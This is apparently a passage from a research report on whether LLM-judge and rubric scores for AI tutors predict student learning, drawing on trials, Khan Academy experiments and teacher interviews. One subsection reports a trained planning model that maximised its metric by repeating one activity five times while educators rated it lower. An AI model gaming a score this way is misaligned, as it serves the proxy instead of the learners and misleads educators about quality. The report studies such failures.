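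The trial would probably have missed a gain of that size. With the planned groups of 375 and 225 students, and the first Star Maths test explaining half of the variation in the second, the margin of error for comparing one AI group with standard remediation is about 0.12 standard deviations. Only 916 students took both tests, so the actual margin is larger. Eedi Labs had calculated a 59% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the two AI groups, which were the largest.

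Tutoring also takes time. The 74 reports that students with human tutors scored slightly lower than the others on Star Maths, probably because they covered less material in more depth. A student who spends ten minutes discussing one mistake has ten fewer minutes to practise the other topics that a broad test measures.

The comparison group was also getting help that may work well. Eedi reports an earlier two-year trial in which pupils who used its platform finished 0.30 standard deviations ahead of pupils who didn't. So the new result shows only that tutoring added nothing detectable to the platform's usual remediation. Star Maths can detect the effects of software, at least in a big enough trial. NFER's *Evaluation of Whizz Education* used it with 10,369 primary pupils and found a gain of one month's progress from a maths program.

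The second trial's shorter quizzes could help explain the gap. Its registration called for up to two, each with eight questions on topics from the previous four weeks of lessons. If tutored students did better on these but not on Star Maths, the broader test probably covered too much to show a real gain. If they did no better on either, the benefit probably faded within weeks.

In the same trial, giving the AI a student's history didn't really improve outcomes, possibly because the AI already had information about the misconception behind each wrong answer. A rubric that rewards personal replies might well have given the tutor that had the history a higher score.

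### Judge scores and the next question

Khan Academy has the data for a more direct comparison. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon et al., 2026) describes experiments that randomly assign Khanmigo conversations to different versions of the tutor. LLM judges score each conversation on criteria such as whether the tutor gives away the answer and whether the student is thinking or just asking for the solution ("cognitive engagement"). The platform also records whether the student gets the next question in the exercise right without Khanmigo's help.

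The table shows five of the experiments. A dash means that the paper lists no statistically significant change.

| Change to the tutor | Gives away the answer | Cognitive engagement | Next question correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 replaces GPT-4o as the tutor | −96.7% ± 4.7% | – | – |
| Shorter guidance from the component that checks the maths | −85.5% ± 5.6% | −18.1% ± 7.5% | – |
| Tutor knows how well the student has mastered the skill | −55.2% ± 7.4% | – | – |
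| Tutor reviews earlier skills and shows a worked example | – | – | +2.7% ± 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 replaces GPT-4o in the component that checks the maths | – | +19.3% ± 12.1% | +3.4% ± 3.4% |

The first three changes greatly reduced how often the tutor gave away the answer, which most rubrics would count as a major improvement, but none of them significantly changed students' success on the next question. The two changes that raised success had no significant effect on how often the tutor gave away answers. One of them made the tutor show more worked examples, which a strict judge of scaffolding might mark down.

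Withholding answers could still help students learn. The margins of error for the next question were around three percentage points, so the experiments could have missed a small benefit. The next question also comes a few minutes later at most, and any benefit from students working something out themselves may take longer to appear.

The positive results are also uncertain. The interval for the last change reaches zero. In another experiment, showing the tutor the student's recent attempts raised success by 3.4% ± 3.8%, which the paper lists among its significant results even though the interval includes zero. Khan Academy ran more than 40 experiments in five months. If none of the changes had any effect, chance would still produce about two significant results for each measure.

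The measure of success also leaves out students who ask Khanmigo for help with the next question. If a new version makes weaker students ask for help more often, they drop out of the count and the success rate rises, even though nobody has learned more. The measure would avoid this if it counted every student who had the first conversation and treated a request for help as not yet being able to do the task alone.

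Udeshi and colleagues expect engaged conversations to lead to new skills, and those skills to improve standardized test results. Over the five months, cognitive engagement rose by 14% and success on the next question rose by 10%. This fits their expectation, but two averages rising together is weak evidence, and the paper doesn't report how closely the two measures moved together across experiments. With more than 40 experiments, Khan Academy could check whether the changes that raised judge scores most also raised success most.

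### What happens when developers aim for the score

Even a score that tracks quality today may stop doing so once developers optimize for it. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) asked an AI tutor to plan five learning activities for a student and make five choices about each, such as how much support to give. Their metric scored each choice by how well it suited the student's situation, then averaged the 25 scores.

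The metric treated the student's situation as fixed and couldn't detect repetition, so the best choice for the first activity was also the best for the other four. A plan therefore scored highest by repeating one ideal activity five times. After the researchers trained a model on high-scoring corrections, it repeated a single activity this way in every case. Its score on the weakest cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 31 trained educators who rated the plans didn't know which came from the trained model, but they noticed the repetition, and their average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

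The study measured educators' opinions, not learning, but a student who has already done an activity four times probably won't gain much from a fifth. Evidence that a score predicts learning can also go out of date. If researchers find such evidence for today's chatbots, they will have to check again after developers have trained new ones to raise the score.

### How much evidence is there?

There is some evidence that rubric scores predict whether students act on feedback, but very little that any quality score predicts what students can later do alone. Lee and Park's study comes closest to testing this directly. Ratings of the tutor's replies added little to predictions of exam results, but the ratings also varied very little.

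Adak and colleagues conclude from the controlled studies in their survey that AI tutors improve learning under some conditions, such as when the help has a sound teaching structure and students engage with it. They also cite a tutor that students found more engaging than reading a text but that produced no significant advantage in short-term learning.

A trial that compares two chatbots can't validate a rubric score, even if the trial measures learning well. If the chatbot with the higher score also produces better test results, the match could be chance, because a score unrelated to learning would match the test results half the time. The chatbots would also differ in many other ways, so something other than the quality the rubric measures may have caused the better results.

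Predicting which students will do well is also a different task from validating a quality score. Emma Brunskill and colleagues at Stanford found that two to five hours of data from educational software can help predict students' results in external tests several months later. Such predictions are useful for finding students who need support. But strong students tend to do well both on the software and in the test, whatever the quality of the explanations they receive. To validate a quality score, researchers have to show that the same student would learn more from a higher-scoring answer.

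### A trial that would test a score

The most direct test would compare how much pupils learn from many versions of an answer. Researchers could write 40 replies to pupils who add fractions wrongly, including hints, worked solutions, drawings and some mediocre explanations. Teachers and LLM judges would score all 40 before any pupil saw them. A program would then randomly assign 2,000 pupils to the replies, 50 to each, and at least a week later every pupil would take the same test without help. If the scores have predictive validity, pupils who got higher-scoring replies should do better on the test.

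It needs this many pupils because the differences between good replies are probably small. If pupils' test results have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average for a group of 50 has a standard error of 20/√50, or 2.8 points. If the true effects of the 40 replies have a standard deviation of only 2 points, most of the variation between groups is chance. Even a perfect quality score would then be expected to correlate with the groups' results at only about √(2² / (2² + 2.8²)) = 0.58. A pretest that explained half the variation between pupils would raise this to about 0.71.

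Researchers could get more data from the same pupils by giving each of them answers on several topics and testing every topic later. They should also record whether pupils read each answer, used it and used it correctly, because a low correlation between scores and learning could mean that the score is poor or that nobody read the answers. They should check, too, whether the best answer depends on what pupils already know. If beginners learn most from one kind of answer and pupils revising for a test learn most from another, a single score for both groups could have almost no correlation with learning, even though teachers could have predicted which kind would help each group.

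Conversations are harder to test than single replies because what an AI tutor writes depends on what the student writes. Researchers could create several versions of the tutor with different instructions and score each version's answers to the same set of student messages before assigning the versions to students.

Parts of this design already exist. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), teachers at English secondary schools ran small randomized trials of an AI science tutor. A platform assigned the students, checked the data and produced the reports, which would make it cheaper to test many versions. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* announces trials for 2027, two of which will test pupils one to three weeks after they use AI tools. Those trials compare only a few ways of using AI, so they may show which works best but won't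 show whether a rubric could have predicted it. If the researchers also had teachers and LLM judges score the conversations before the results were known, several such trials together could begin to answer that question.

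## What do expert interviews reveal that scores miss, and how far can they be trusted?

A trial can show which replies helped pupils most, but a developer also needs to know how to improve the others, and a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't show that. In an interview, an expert explains the reasons for a judgement, and the interviewer can ask what would have earned the reply a 5.

### What eight teachers said about replies they rated highly

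*Partnering with AI* (Scholz, Singla and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings and reasons from the same teachers about the same replies, so that the two could be compared. The replies came from a system that helps pupils practise recursion in Python, where a program solves a problem by calling itself on a smaller version of it. The system ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, both now old models. It gave strong pupils broad hints and weaker pupils more explicit guidance, including pieces of code. At least seven of ten LLM judges had to approve a reply, so the teachers mostly commented on replies that had already passed this check.

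The eight teachers taught computer science at German secondary schools and had two to 20 years' experience. Each 90-minute session began with questions about how the teacher worked and what good feedback meant to them. The teacher then tried the system and went through up to 20 requests for help, which the researchers had written based on common mistakes. For each request, the teacher described the feedback they would give before seeing the AI's reply, then rated and discussed the reply. The study used 60 requests in three sets of 20, and two or three teachers judged each set.

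The teachers found 55 of the 60 replies correct and five partly correct. Out of 5, the replies averaged 3.84 for sound teaching, 4.04 for being easy to understand and 3.89 for helping the pupil to progress. The averages differed a little by type of pupil:

| | Strong pupil | Weak pupil | Pupil who has written no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound teaching | 4.02 | 3.84 | 3.76 |
| Easy to understand | 4.00 | 4.17 | 3.89 |
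| Helps the pupil to progress | 4.14 | 3.98 | 3.52 |

A developer with only these numbers would conclude that the system was good and needed some work on its replies to pupils who hadn't started. The conversations were more informative. One teacher would have answered a certain question only if the class had already discussed it, and another said that the right feedback depended on how far the lesson had got. The system received the task, the pupil's level, the code and the question, but nothing about the lesson, so a reply that would suit a pupil later in the lesson could confuse her if it came too early.

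Teachers also described help that the system couldn't give. They watch pupils work on paper and step in when they see a mistake, whereas the system waited for the pupil to ask. They also draw examples or have pupils draw them. None of the rating questions covered timing or drawings. Pupils who have written nothing may be the ones who most need a drawing, which could help explain the 3.52, though Scholz and colleagues don't connect the two findings.

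The interviews also explained some of the praise. One teacher thought they might have needed five minutes to find an error that the AI spotted at once. Another had no idea how a strong pupil could extend a finished task, and said the AI was really good at this.

The averages also hid considerable disagreement. Scholz and colleagues sorted the ratings into negative, neutral and positive and calculated a disagreement score from 0 to 1 for each set of replies. For sound teaching, the scores were between 0.40 and 0.50. The set with a score of 0.50 had only two raters, so their ratings fell into different categories for half of the replies. These two teachers disagreed about whether a term such as "stack overflow", an error caused by a program calling itself too many times, was too advanced for pupils. Two teachers who rated another set disagreed about whether a hint should reveal a missing calculation.

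Disagreement was higher, at 0.55 to 0.75, about whether the AI's reply was better than the teacher's own feedback. If teachers had picked one of the three categories at random, disagreement would have averaged about 0.67. But differing ratings needn't contradict each other, because the same reply can be better than one teacher's usual feedback and worse than another's.

Individual teachers' average ratings for sound teaching ranged from 3.20 to 4.61. The highest came from a teacher whom the researchers had interviewed, before building the system, about how to respond to different pupils. They designed the system's replies partly around this teacher's answers. The high rating suggests that the system followed the teacher's advice well, but it is weak evidence that other teachers would like the result.

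### Accepting the reasons but rejecting the score

A similar gap between numbers and reasons appears when experts check LLM judges. In *Judging the Judges*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs evaluate 12 American school science units on nine criteria. For each criterion, each model gave a score from 0 to 3, its reasons and a suggestion for improvement. Two science education experts reviewed all 324 evaluations, marked whether they agreed with each part and wrote comments.

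| Model | Average score it gave | Experts agreed with the score | Experts agreed with the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% |

Across the three models, the experts agreed with 69.6% of the scores and 86.1% of the reasons. Claude accounts for most of the difference. The experts rejected 63% of its scores but accepted 81.6% of its reasons, so in at least 45% of cases they must have accepted the reasons but rejected the score. Claude apparently deducted too many points for shortcomings that the experts agreed were there. A developer who compared only the scores would discard Claude as a poor judge, when it may only need clearer instructions about how many points to deduct for each shortcoming.

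Gemini's 87.1% is less impressive than it looks, because He et al. chose units from programmes with a reputation for high quality. A judge that gave every unit full marks would have done well, and Gemini came close to doing that. The study therefore can't show whether Gemini would notice a bad unit. The experts also saw each model's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

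The two experts often disagreed with each other, especially about physical science, where kappa was about 0.29. In one lesson, eight- and nine-year-olds built sculptures that balanced on a point. One expert gave the lesson a 3 because pupils predicted, tested and revised their ideas. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompted pupils to use ideas such as force, and thought the lesson could turn into arts and crafts. He et al. conclude that the experts had different beliefs about what counts as science.

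That is plausible, but the experts wrote their comments, and nobody could ask them a follow-up question. Suppose the lesson ended by asking pupils which forces kept the sculpture up. If the second expert then gave it a 3, their original objection was only that the question was missing. If the first expert disliked the new ending because pupils should discover the idea for themselves, the two experts wanted different things from the lesson.

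### Preferences, conditions and aims

Even a strong preference can be hard to act on without the reasons for it. In *Evaluation of LLM-based Explanations for a Learning Analytics Dashboard*, Deriyeva and Paassen (2025) showed 12 university educators a dashboard that tracks a student's progress. The educators preferred an LLM's explanations of the student's skills to those by human teachers by 1.34 standard deviations, and its advice on what the student should do next by 0.95. Deriyeva and Paassen suggest that the educators liked the longer, more detailed text. They collected opinions as well as ratings but don't report the educators' reasons, so the detail may have been useful or may only have looked thorough. An interviewer could have explored this by asking each educator to cross out every sentence a student wouldn't need.

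Interviews can also show that a rating holds only for a particular use. In *LLM-generated Feedback in Real Classes and Beyond*, Jia, Cui and colleagues used an older system to give graduate computing students automated feedback on project reports. The 28 students who answered a questionnaire rated its helpfulness 4.04 out of 5 on average. The researchers also interviewed the instructor after he had read all the reports and feedback. He saw some value in the feedback but thought sending it straight to students was risky. He preferred to use it as a first draft, with the ability to adjust its tone and focus. The students' rating doesn't distinguish between these two uses, though the interview gives only one instructor's view.

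In *From Vision to Practice*, by Egetenmeier, Rachbauer and Strickroth, lecturers in Munich from several disciplines reviewed GPT-4o's feedback on students' reflections. Five thought it needed little or no change before students saw it. Yet lecturers repeatedly commented that it was generic and fitted the aims of the session poorly, and one felt it was "soulless". Another realized from reading it that some points in the lecture should have been clearer, which is useful to know but unrelated to the quality of the feedback. The lecturers sent their comments by email and chose what to write about, so a lecturer who didn't mention a fault may still have noticed it.

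Sometimes experts disagree because they want different things from education. For *The acceptability of AI in higher education*, Richter and Uhl interviewed 11 professors at three Bavarian universities for 10 to 15 minutes each. Three described education mainly as acquiring skills and competencies and were fairly open to AI in teaching. The other eight described it as personal development through contact with other people and had more reservations. One of the three spoke of an effective transfer of knowledge, while one of the eight said that transferring knowledge didn't really count as education. A chatbot that explains a topic clearly and correctly would do what the first professor wants, but the second wouldn't consider that education.

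This evidence is suggestive at best. The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared and asked about AI in general, so nobody judged an actual answer. The three professors who favoured competencies also seem to have been the only three from a business school, so their discipline could explain their openness just as well. However, Richter and Uhl ruled out a general dislike of technology, since nearly all the professors used it often in their teaching.

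The findings of these studies fall into four kinds, which call for different responses:

| What the expert provides | Example | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A missing criterion | Teachers step in when they see a pupil going wrong | Judge when help arrives as well as what it contains |
| A reason for a score | Experts accept Claude's criticisms but not the points it took off | Adjust the scoring and keep the criticisms |
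| A condition | A teacher would answer only if the class had covered the topic | Tell the chatbot what the class has covered |
| A disagreement about aims | Professors differ on whether transferring knowledge is education | Report both views, and let the school or university decide |

### Planning the interviews

Suppose four teachers rated the hint about two fifths 1, 1, 5 and 5, and a developer wants to know why. The developer must first decide whom to interview. It helps to include someone who knows fractions and the usual mistakes with them, as well as the pupils' own teacher, who knows whether they have compared fractions yet and how long they will persist with a question. One person may know all this, but the developer should check. One Munich lecturer declined to correct a student's text about music because music was outside the lecturer's expertise.

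People are easily influenced by what they have just read or said, so the order of the session matters. The expert should first write the reply they would give, as the teachers in Scholz and colleagues' study described theirs. They should then read the chatbot's reply and rate it before any discussion. If the expert changes the rating while talking, the interviewer should record both ratings and ask why it changed.

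An expert can discuss perhaps a dozen replies in an hour, so most of them should be replies with conflicting scores, such as one that an LLM judge gave a 5 and teachers gave a 2, or one that teachers disagreed about. The developer should also include a few replies that all the raters scored highly, in case the expert sees a fault they missed. Because the developer picked these replies for being unusual, their average rating would not represent the AI's replies as a whole.

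The expert can think aloud while reading, which means saying whatever comes to mind without stopping to justify it. This shows what the expert notices first and where they hesitate, before they have had time to compose a tidy explanation. After that, the interviewer can ask more pointed questions:

- What do you expect the pupil to do next?
- What would you change for a weaker student?
- What would make you change your rating?
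- Another teacher gave this reply a 1. What might they have been thinking of?

The interviewer should avoid questions that suggest an answer, such as "Don't you think the hint is too vague?"

### Two questions about the hint

Here is how two of those questions might work with the fractions example. The answers are made up.

The interviewer asks a teacher who rated the hint 1 what she would change for a weaker student. She says this student can't compare fractions, so she would have him draw two bars of the same length, shade half of one and two fifths of the other, and compare them. A teacher who rated the hint 5 gives almost the same answer. So the two teachers agree about how to teach such a student, but they had imagined different students when they rated the hint. The developer can keep the hint and have the chatbot offer the drawing to students who need it.

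Next, the interviewer asks what would make each teacher change her rating. The first would raise hers to 5 if she knew the pupil could compare fractions. The second would lower hers to 2 if the pupil guessed "bigger" and the chatbot just repeated the question. The second teacher's answer depends on the chatbot's next message, which she hadn't seen when she rated the hint.

A third teacher might still give the hint a 1, even for a pupil who can compare fractions, because the test is tomorrow and the pupil needs a method that gets marks. Learning more about what the pupil knows wouldn't change his mind, because he disagrees about what the help is for. He gives the same rating as the first teacher, but a developer couldn't satisfy him by adding a drawing.

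### Making sense of the transcripts

After the interviews, researchers code the transcripts by labelling each relevant statement and grouping similar labels into themes. For example, "I'd have him draw two bars" might be labelled "drawing" and grouped with a later statement about number lines under the theme "show the sizes". Scholz and colleagues first grouped their labels into 120 detailed themes and then into 20 broader ones.

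Coders can find what they expect to find. Richter and Uhl started with the hypothesis that professors who saw education as personal development would be more reluctant to use AI, and read the transcripts with that idea in mind. It would be safer for one coder to classify each professor's view of education without seeing the passages about AI, and for another to classify the attitude to AI without seeing the rest. For any set of interviews, two people should code some of the transcripts separately, discuss where they differ, and look for statements that contradict a theme.

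Interview findings are more useful when they include how many experts raised each theme. Scholz and colleagues write that "many" participants praised the system's ability to find errors, and they quote individual teachers on its faults, but they don't give counts. A reader can't tell whether the comment about what the class had already discussed reflects one teacher's habit or a view most of the eight shared.

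Researchers usually stop interviewing when new conversations add little, a point they call saturation. *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* traces the idea to a 1967 book by the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss. Several studies have since measured how many interviews it takes, and *Characterising and justifying sample size sufficiency in interview-based studies* collects their results. In one set of 60 interviews with fairly similar people, the themes were complete by the 12th. Another study had covered all its planned topics by the 17th, and research across several sites and cultures needed 20 to 40 interviews to find the themes common to them. Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024), in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, note that researchers still don't agree on a minimum.

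One practical rule is to analyse ten interviews and then continue until three in a row produce nothing new, because rarer views take longer to turn up. If 10% of teachers would mention a particular fault, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen teachers mentions it is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. This is 57% for eight teachers, 72% for 12 and 83% for 17. So Scholz and colleagues could easily have missed such a fault, especially since each teacher saw only a third of the replies.

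Saturation can also come too early. A dozen teachers from the same school may stop producing new ideas because they trained together and use the same textbook. The developer should include people who are likely to disagree, such as a teacher of struggling pupils and one who prepares pupils for competitions.

### Experts can forget what beginners find hard

A more serious worry is that the experts may be wrong. In *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, Nathan and Koedinger (2000) asked 67 American maths teachers to rank problems by how hard their students would find them. In one problem, a waiter multiplied his hourly wage by the six hours he worked, added $66 in tips and got $81.90. Another presented the same calculation as an equation, x · 6 + 66 = 81.90. On average, the teachers expected the equation to be easier.

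Students found the equations harder than the story problems. In a group of 76 high-school students, 59% solved story problems of this kind but only 37% solved the equations. Among 171 students the following year, the figures were 60% and 29%. Many students solved the story by working backwards (81.90 − 66 = 15.90, and 15.90 / 6 = 2.65), without needing an equation. Teachers seem to have assumed that students would have to translate the story into an equation first. A teacher who believes this might praise a chatbot that begins "Let x be Ted's hourly wage" and mark down one that suggests subtracting the tips, which many students would find easier.

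*Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) presents the mistake as an example of how advanced knowledge of a subject can blind people to a beginner's difficulties. It compares teachers' rankings with students' results using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings match perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0 for 39 high-school teachers and 0.733 for 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* reports a similar pattern among 48 trainees. Those with more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems.

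This is a good reason to choose experts who work with beginners, but not to give up on experts altogether. Nathan and Koedinger's teachers were right about much of what makes problems hard, including the position of the unknown number, and their overall ranking had a tau of 0.61 with students' results. The two groups of teachers may also differ less than the taus of 0 and 0.733 suggest, because each tau compares only six types of problem and the students weren't the teachers' own. But experience in education doesn't always prevent misjudgments, since the 35 education researchers Nathan and Koedinger also asked tended to make the same mistake about the algebra problems.

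The interviewer can guard against this by asking for predictions and checking them. A teacher who likes the hint about two fifths could estimate how many of 20 beginners would answer it correctly. If the teacher estimates 15 and only six do, the developer learns that the hint is harder than the teacher thought and that the teacher may overestimate what beginners can do.

### Experts know more than they can explain

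Experts also struggle to describe what they do. Nathan and colleagues point out that practice makes some steps automatic, so experts who think aloud may not remember those steps and can't report them. For example, a teacher may know at a glance that a pupil is guessing without being able to explain how they can tell.

In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether an LLM could recover this knowledge from what experts do. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors and turned their answers into a three-step framework: work out the type of mistake, choose a strategy and identify its purpose. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of 320 conversations in which a primary-school pupil made a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. GPT-4o used these to write a guide to how the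 experts think.

The researchers then randomly assigned 456 people who had never tutored maths to different guidance, and asked each person to reply to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the average of these two scores with the experts' scores.

| Guidance the novices received | Points behind the experts |
|---|---|
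| None | 0.84 |
| Framework from the interviews | 0.43 |
| LLM's guide, written without conversations | 0.48 |
| LLM's guide from the conversations, limited to three steps | 0.46 |
| LLM's guide from the conversations, with no limit (eight steps) | −0.09 |

The eight-step guide reduced the gap by 0.517 points more than the interview framework did. Most of that advantage was in caring, where the difference was 0.818 points, while the difference in usefulness was about 0.2 and not statistically significant. Novices using the guide were told to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and around 60% of their replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". That habit is easy to teach, and the chatbot's reply that gave a wrong rule also opened with "Nice try!" Eight experienced tutors who checked a sample of the scores agreed with GPT-4o more closely about caring (a rank correlation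 of 0.79) than about usefulness (0.54).

The format of the guidance also mattered. When the LLM had to limit its guide to three steps, the guide did no better than the interview framework. That framework classifies seven types of mistake, 11 strategies and 11 purposes, and a novice still has to choose among them, whereas the eight-step guide is a list of instructions. The experiment therefore compares two documents in different formats, and its results don't fully support the paper's title. The interviews might have produced a better result if the interviewer had asked the four tutors for instructions that a beginner could follow.

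Still, the experts' conversations contained knowledge that general advice lacks. In another test, GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using either the guide from the conversations or one of two sets of general teaching tips from the internet. Replies written with the guide scored 0.40 and 0.60 points higher for usefulness than those written with the two sets of tips, though the overall scores were about the same.

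Interviewers should collect what experts do as well as what they say. If a teacher writes her own reply first, the interviewer can ask about anything in it that her explanation leaves out. The interviewer can also show her two replies that differ in one detail, such as "Is two fifths bigger or smaller than one half?" and "Is two fifths smaller than one half?" If she consistently prefers the first, she has a criterion she may never have put into words, perhaps that a question shouldn't hint at its own answer.

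### Teachers have a stake in the answer

Teachers who judge an AI tutor may feel that they are judging their own replacement. The main limitations that Scholz and colleagues report all concern things a teacher in the room can do, such as noticing a problem early or reaching for a sheet of paper. These limitations may be real, but a teacher worried about being replaced would also emphasize them.

This worry doesn't seem to control what teachers say. The same teachers readily admitted that the AI found errors faster than they could, and Deriyeva and Paassen's educators preferred the LLM's explanations to the teachers'. Teachers may also feel pressure to hold back criticism, since it is awkward to criticize a system in front of the people who built it. Someone outside the development team could conduct the interviews.

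Blind ratings, with some replies by human tutors mixed in, would also help. If teachers call the AI's replies soulless only when they know the source, their complaint is about AI in general. The interviewer should also ask the expert to point to the words that cause a problem. A teacher who objects that the hint "lacks the human touch" may be right, but the objection that it ignores the pupil's working is more useful to a developer.

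### What interviews can't establish

Interviews with a few experts can't establish how common a fault is, even if the experts are honest and remember everything. If three of eight randomly chosen teachers mention a fault, the share of all teachers who would mention it could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%. Counting the teachers who mention a fault also doesn't measure how many replies contain it. If a chatbot teaches a wrong rule in 2% of its replies, a teacher who reads 20 random replies has a 67% chance of seeing no example, and a random set of 60 has a 30% chance of containing none. Measuring how often the fault occurs requires checking many more replies, but checkers can use the interviews to decide what to look for.

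Interviews also cannot establish whether students learn. The teachers Scholz and colleagues interviewed were confident that drawing an example helps struggling pupils understand recursion, and they may well be right. But the requests for help came from researchers, and no pupil read the replies, so the teachers' idea still needs a randomized trial that tests pupils later.

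## How can experts' knowledge be turned into scoring criteria?

An expert can discuss only a few replies in an interview, but a chatbot may write thousands in a day. For an LLM judge to score the rest as the expert would, somebody has to write down what the expert looks for. The wording has to be specific enough that a machine, or a teacher who wasn't at the interview, would apply it in the same way. Some of what the expert knows is lost when it is turned into written criteria.

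### One remark, five steps

A pupil who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is given a hint: is two fifths bigger or smaller than one half? A teacher who reads the hint might say, "He'll just guess. He can't see how big they are."

The developer first collects the reasons behind the remark. Like the teachers in the interview example, this teacher would have the pupil draw and shade two bars, and would give the hint only to pupils who can already compare fractions.

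Experts seem to give more useful reasons when they have a particular case in front of them. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, studied a codebook, a set of written definitions for labelling what tutors do. Two experts had met every week for six months to revise it. The researchers went back to its earliest version, had six LLMs use it to label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions, and picked out cases where the LLMs disagreed strongly. They then tried several ways of using experts' time to improve the early version:

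| Codebook the LLMs used | Labels that matched the experts' |
|---|---|
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% |
| LLM's revision, after experts answered questions about the rules without seeing the cases | 60.5% at best |
| LLM's revision, after experts labelled disputed cases and gave reasons | 64.9% |

The last method took only a few hours of the experts' time. But these experts already knew the task well, so a team new to it would probably need longer.

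Next, the developer groups the drawing with similar suggestions from other teachers under the theme "make the sizes visible". "He'll give up" may not belong there, because it could be about the pupil's patience. Groups that are too broad hide differences. *Practitioner Voices Summit* (2026) found 211 criteria in teachers' 55 rubrics for judging AI tools. It separated criteria about the quality of teaching materials from criteria about saving the teacher's time, which a single heading such as "useful" would have merged.

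"Make the sizes visible" is still only a theme. To turn it into a rule, the developer has to say what a scorer would see in the reply. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, give each criterion at least four parts: when it applies, what it requires, where it stops, and examples. A first version for the fractions remark might look like this:

| Part | First version |
|---|---|
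| When it applies | The pupil has added fractions wrongly and hasn't shown that he can compare them |
| What it requires | The reply has the pupil make a drawing that shows the sizes of the fractions |
| Where it stops | Telling the pupil to "draw a picture", without saying what to draw, doesn't count |
| Example that passes | "Draw two bars of the same length. Shade half of one and two fifths of the other. What do you notice?" |
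| Example that fails | "Is two fifths bigger or smaller than one half?" |

The instruction to "draw a picture" is a near miss, a case that looks as if it should pass but doesn't. Ahtisham and colleagues also used near misses in their definitions of tutors' moves to show where one category ends and another begins.

The fourth step is to try the rule on new replies. Suppose two teachers and an LLM judge apply it to 20 replies that nobody used in writing it, and the judge differs from the teachers on three:

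- One reply asks the pupil to imagine eating half of one chocolate bar and two fifths of another. The judge fails it because it contains no drawing, but both teachers pass it.
- Another has the pupil draw the bars and then tells him that two fifths is smaller. The judge passes it. The teachers fail it, because the pupil no longer needs to look at his drawing.
- A third has no drawing, and the judge fails it. But the pupil had compared two fractions correctly three messages earlier, so the teachers say that he didn't need one.

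The last step is to revise the rule. To fix the first two cases, the developer should reword it to say that the reply must give the pupil "a concrete way to see the sizes" and "leave the comparison to him". The third case only requires a judge that can read the earlier messages. The developer should then test the revised rule on another 20 replies.

### What the rule leaves out

The teacher made a prediction about one boy, but the scoring rule describes only the text of a reply, so a reply can fully meet the rule and the boy may still guess.

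She may also have known that he guesses when he is tired, or that the class spent last week drawing bars and is sick of them. The rule relies only on what the conversation shows. A quiet pupil who can compare fractions looks like one who can't, so the rule would require a drawing for both. The rule is also stricter than she is. She might forgive a missing drawing if the chatbot offered one as soon as the pupil hesitated, but a judge that sees one reply at a time can't take that later offer into account.

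A developer can recover some of this, for example by telling the judge what the class has covered or by having it score several turns together. Storing the teacher's original remark next to the rule also helps. If someone later proposes accepting any reply with a picture, the remark shows why a picture of a smiling pizza shouldn't count.

### Should an LLM write the criteria?

An LLM can draft criteria in seconds, and most of the studies here use one at some stage, but the results are poor when it works without experts. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which concerns AI systems that write research reports, found that LLM judges agreed more with people when short, concrete examples were added to human-written criteria. Having an LLM expand the criteria lowered agreement by 15–20%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a test in which GPT-4o's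 accuracy as a judge fell from 55.6% to 42.9% when it used rubrics that an LLM had written without special care.

More precise wording can also create a false sense of progress. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with people. In the chocolate bar example, an LLM could resolve the ambiguity by ruling that only drawings count, and every judge would then give the same wrong verdict. As He and colleagues point out, an LLM revising a rule without guidance lacks information about which side of a boundary the experts would choose.

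An LLM does better when it infers criteria from what experts have written. In Yoshida and colleagues' method, an LLM reads reviewers' comments on drafts, infers a rubric and uses it to predict the comments on other passages. It then revises the rubric where the predictions were wrong. Another LLM scored the predictions from 0 to 10 on whether they raised the same concerns as the reviewers' actual comments, in the same detail. The average score across nine tasks was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after revision.

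Those averages overstate how well the method works, because in seven of the nine tasks the comments had been generated from an existing rubric, so there was certain to be a rubric to find. In the two tasks with real reviewers' comments, on research proposals and essays, the full method added only 0.42 and 0.73 points, perhaps because real reviewers respond to things that no short list of rules captures.

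Even a well-written rule may have little effect on the judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for medical answers without changing the answers. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. A small, old LLM wrote the reversed criteria, so faulty reversals may explain some of the failures, but hardly most of them, since researchers checked the criteria by hand. A developer could test the fractions rule the same way, by reversing it to reward replies that give the pupil no way to see the sizes. If the scores barely change, the judge is basing them on something other than the rule.

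### Twelve weeks with the InstructAI team

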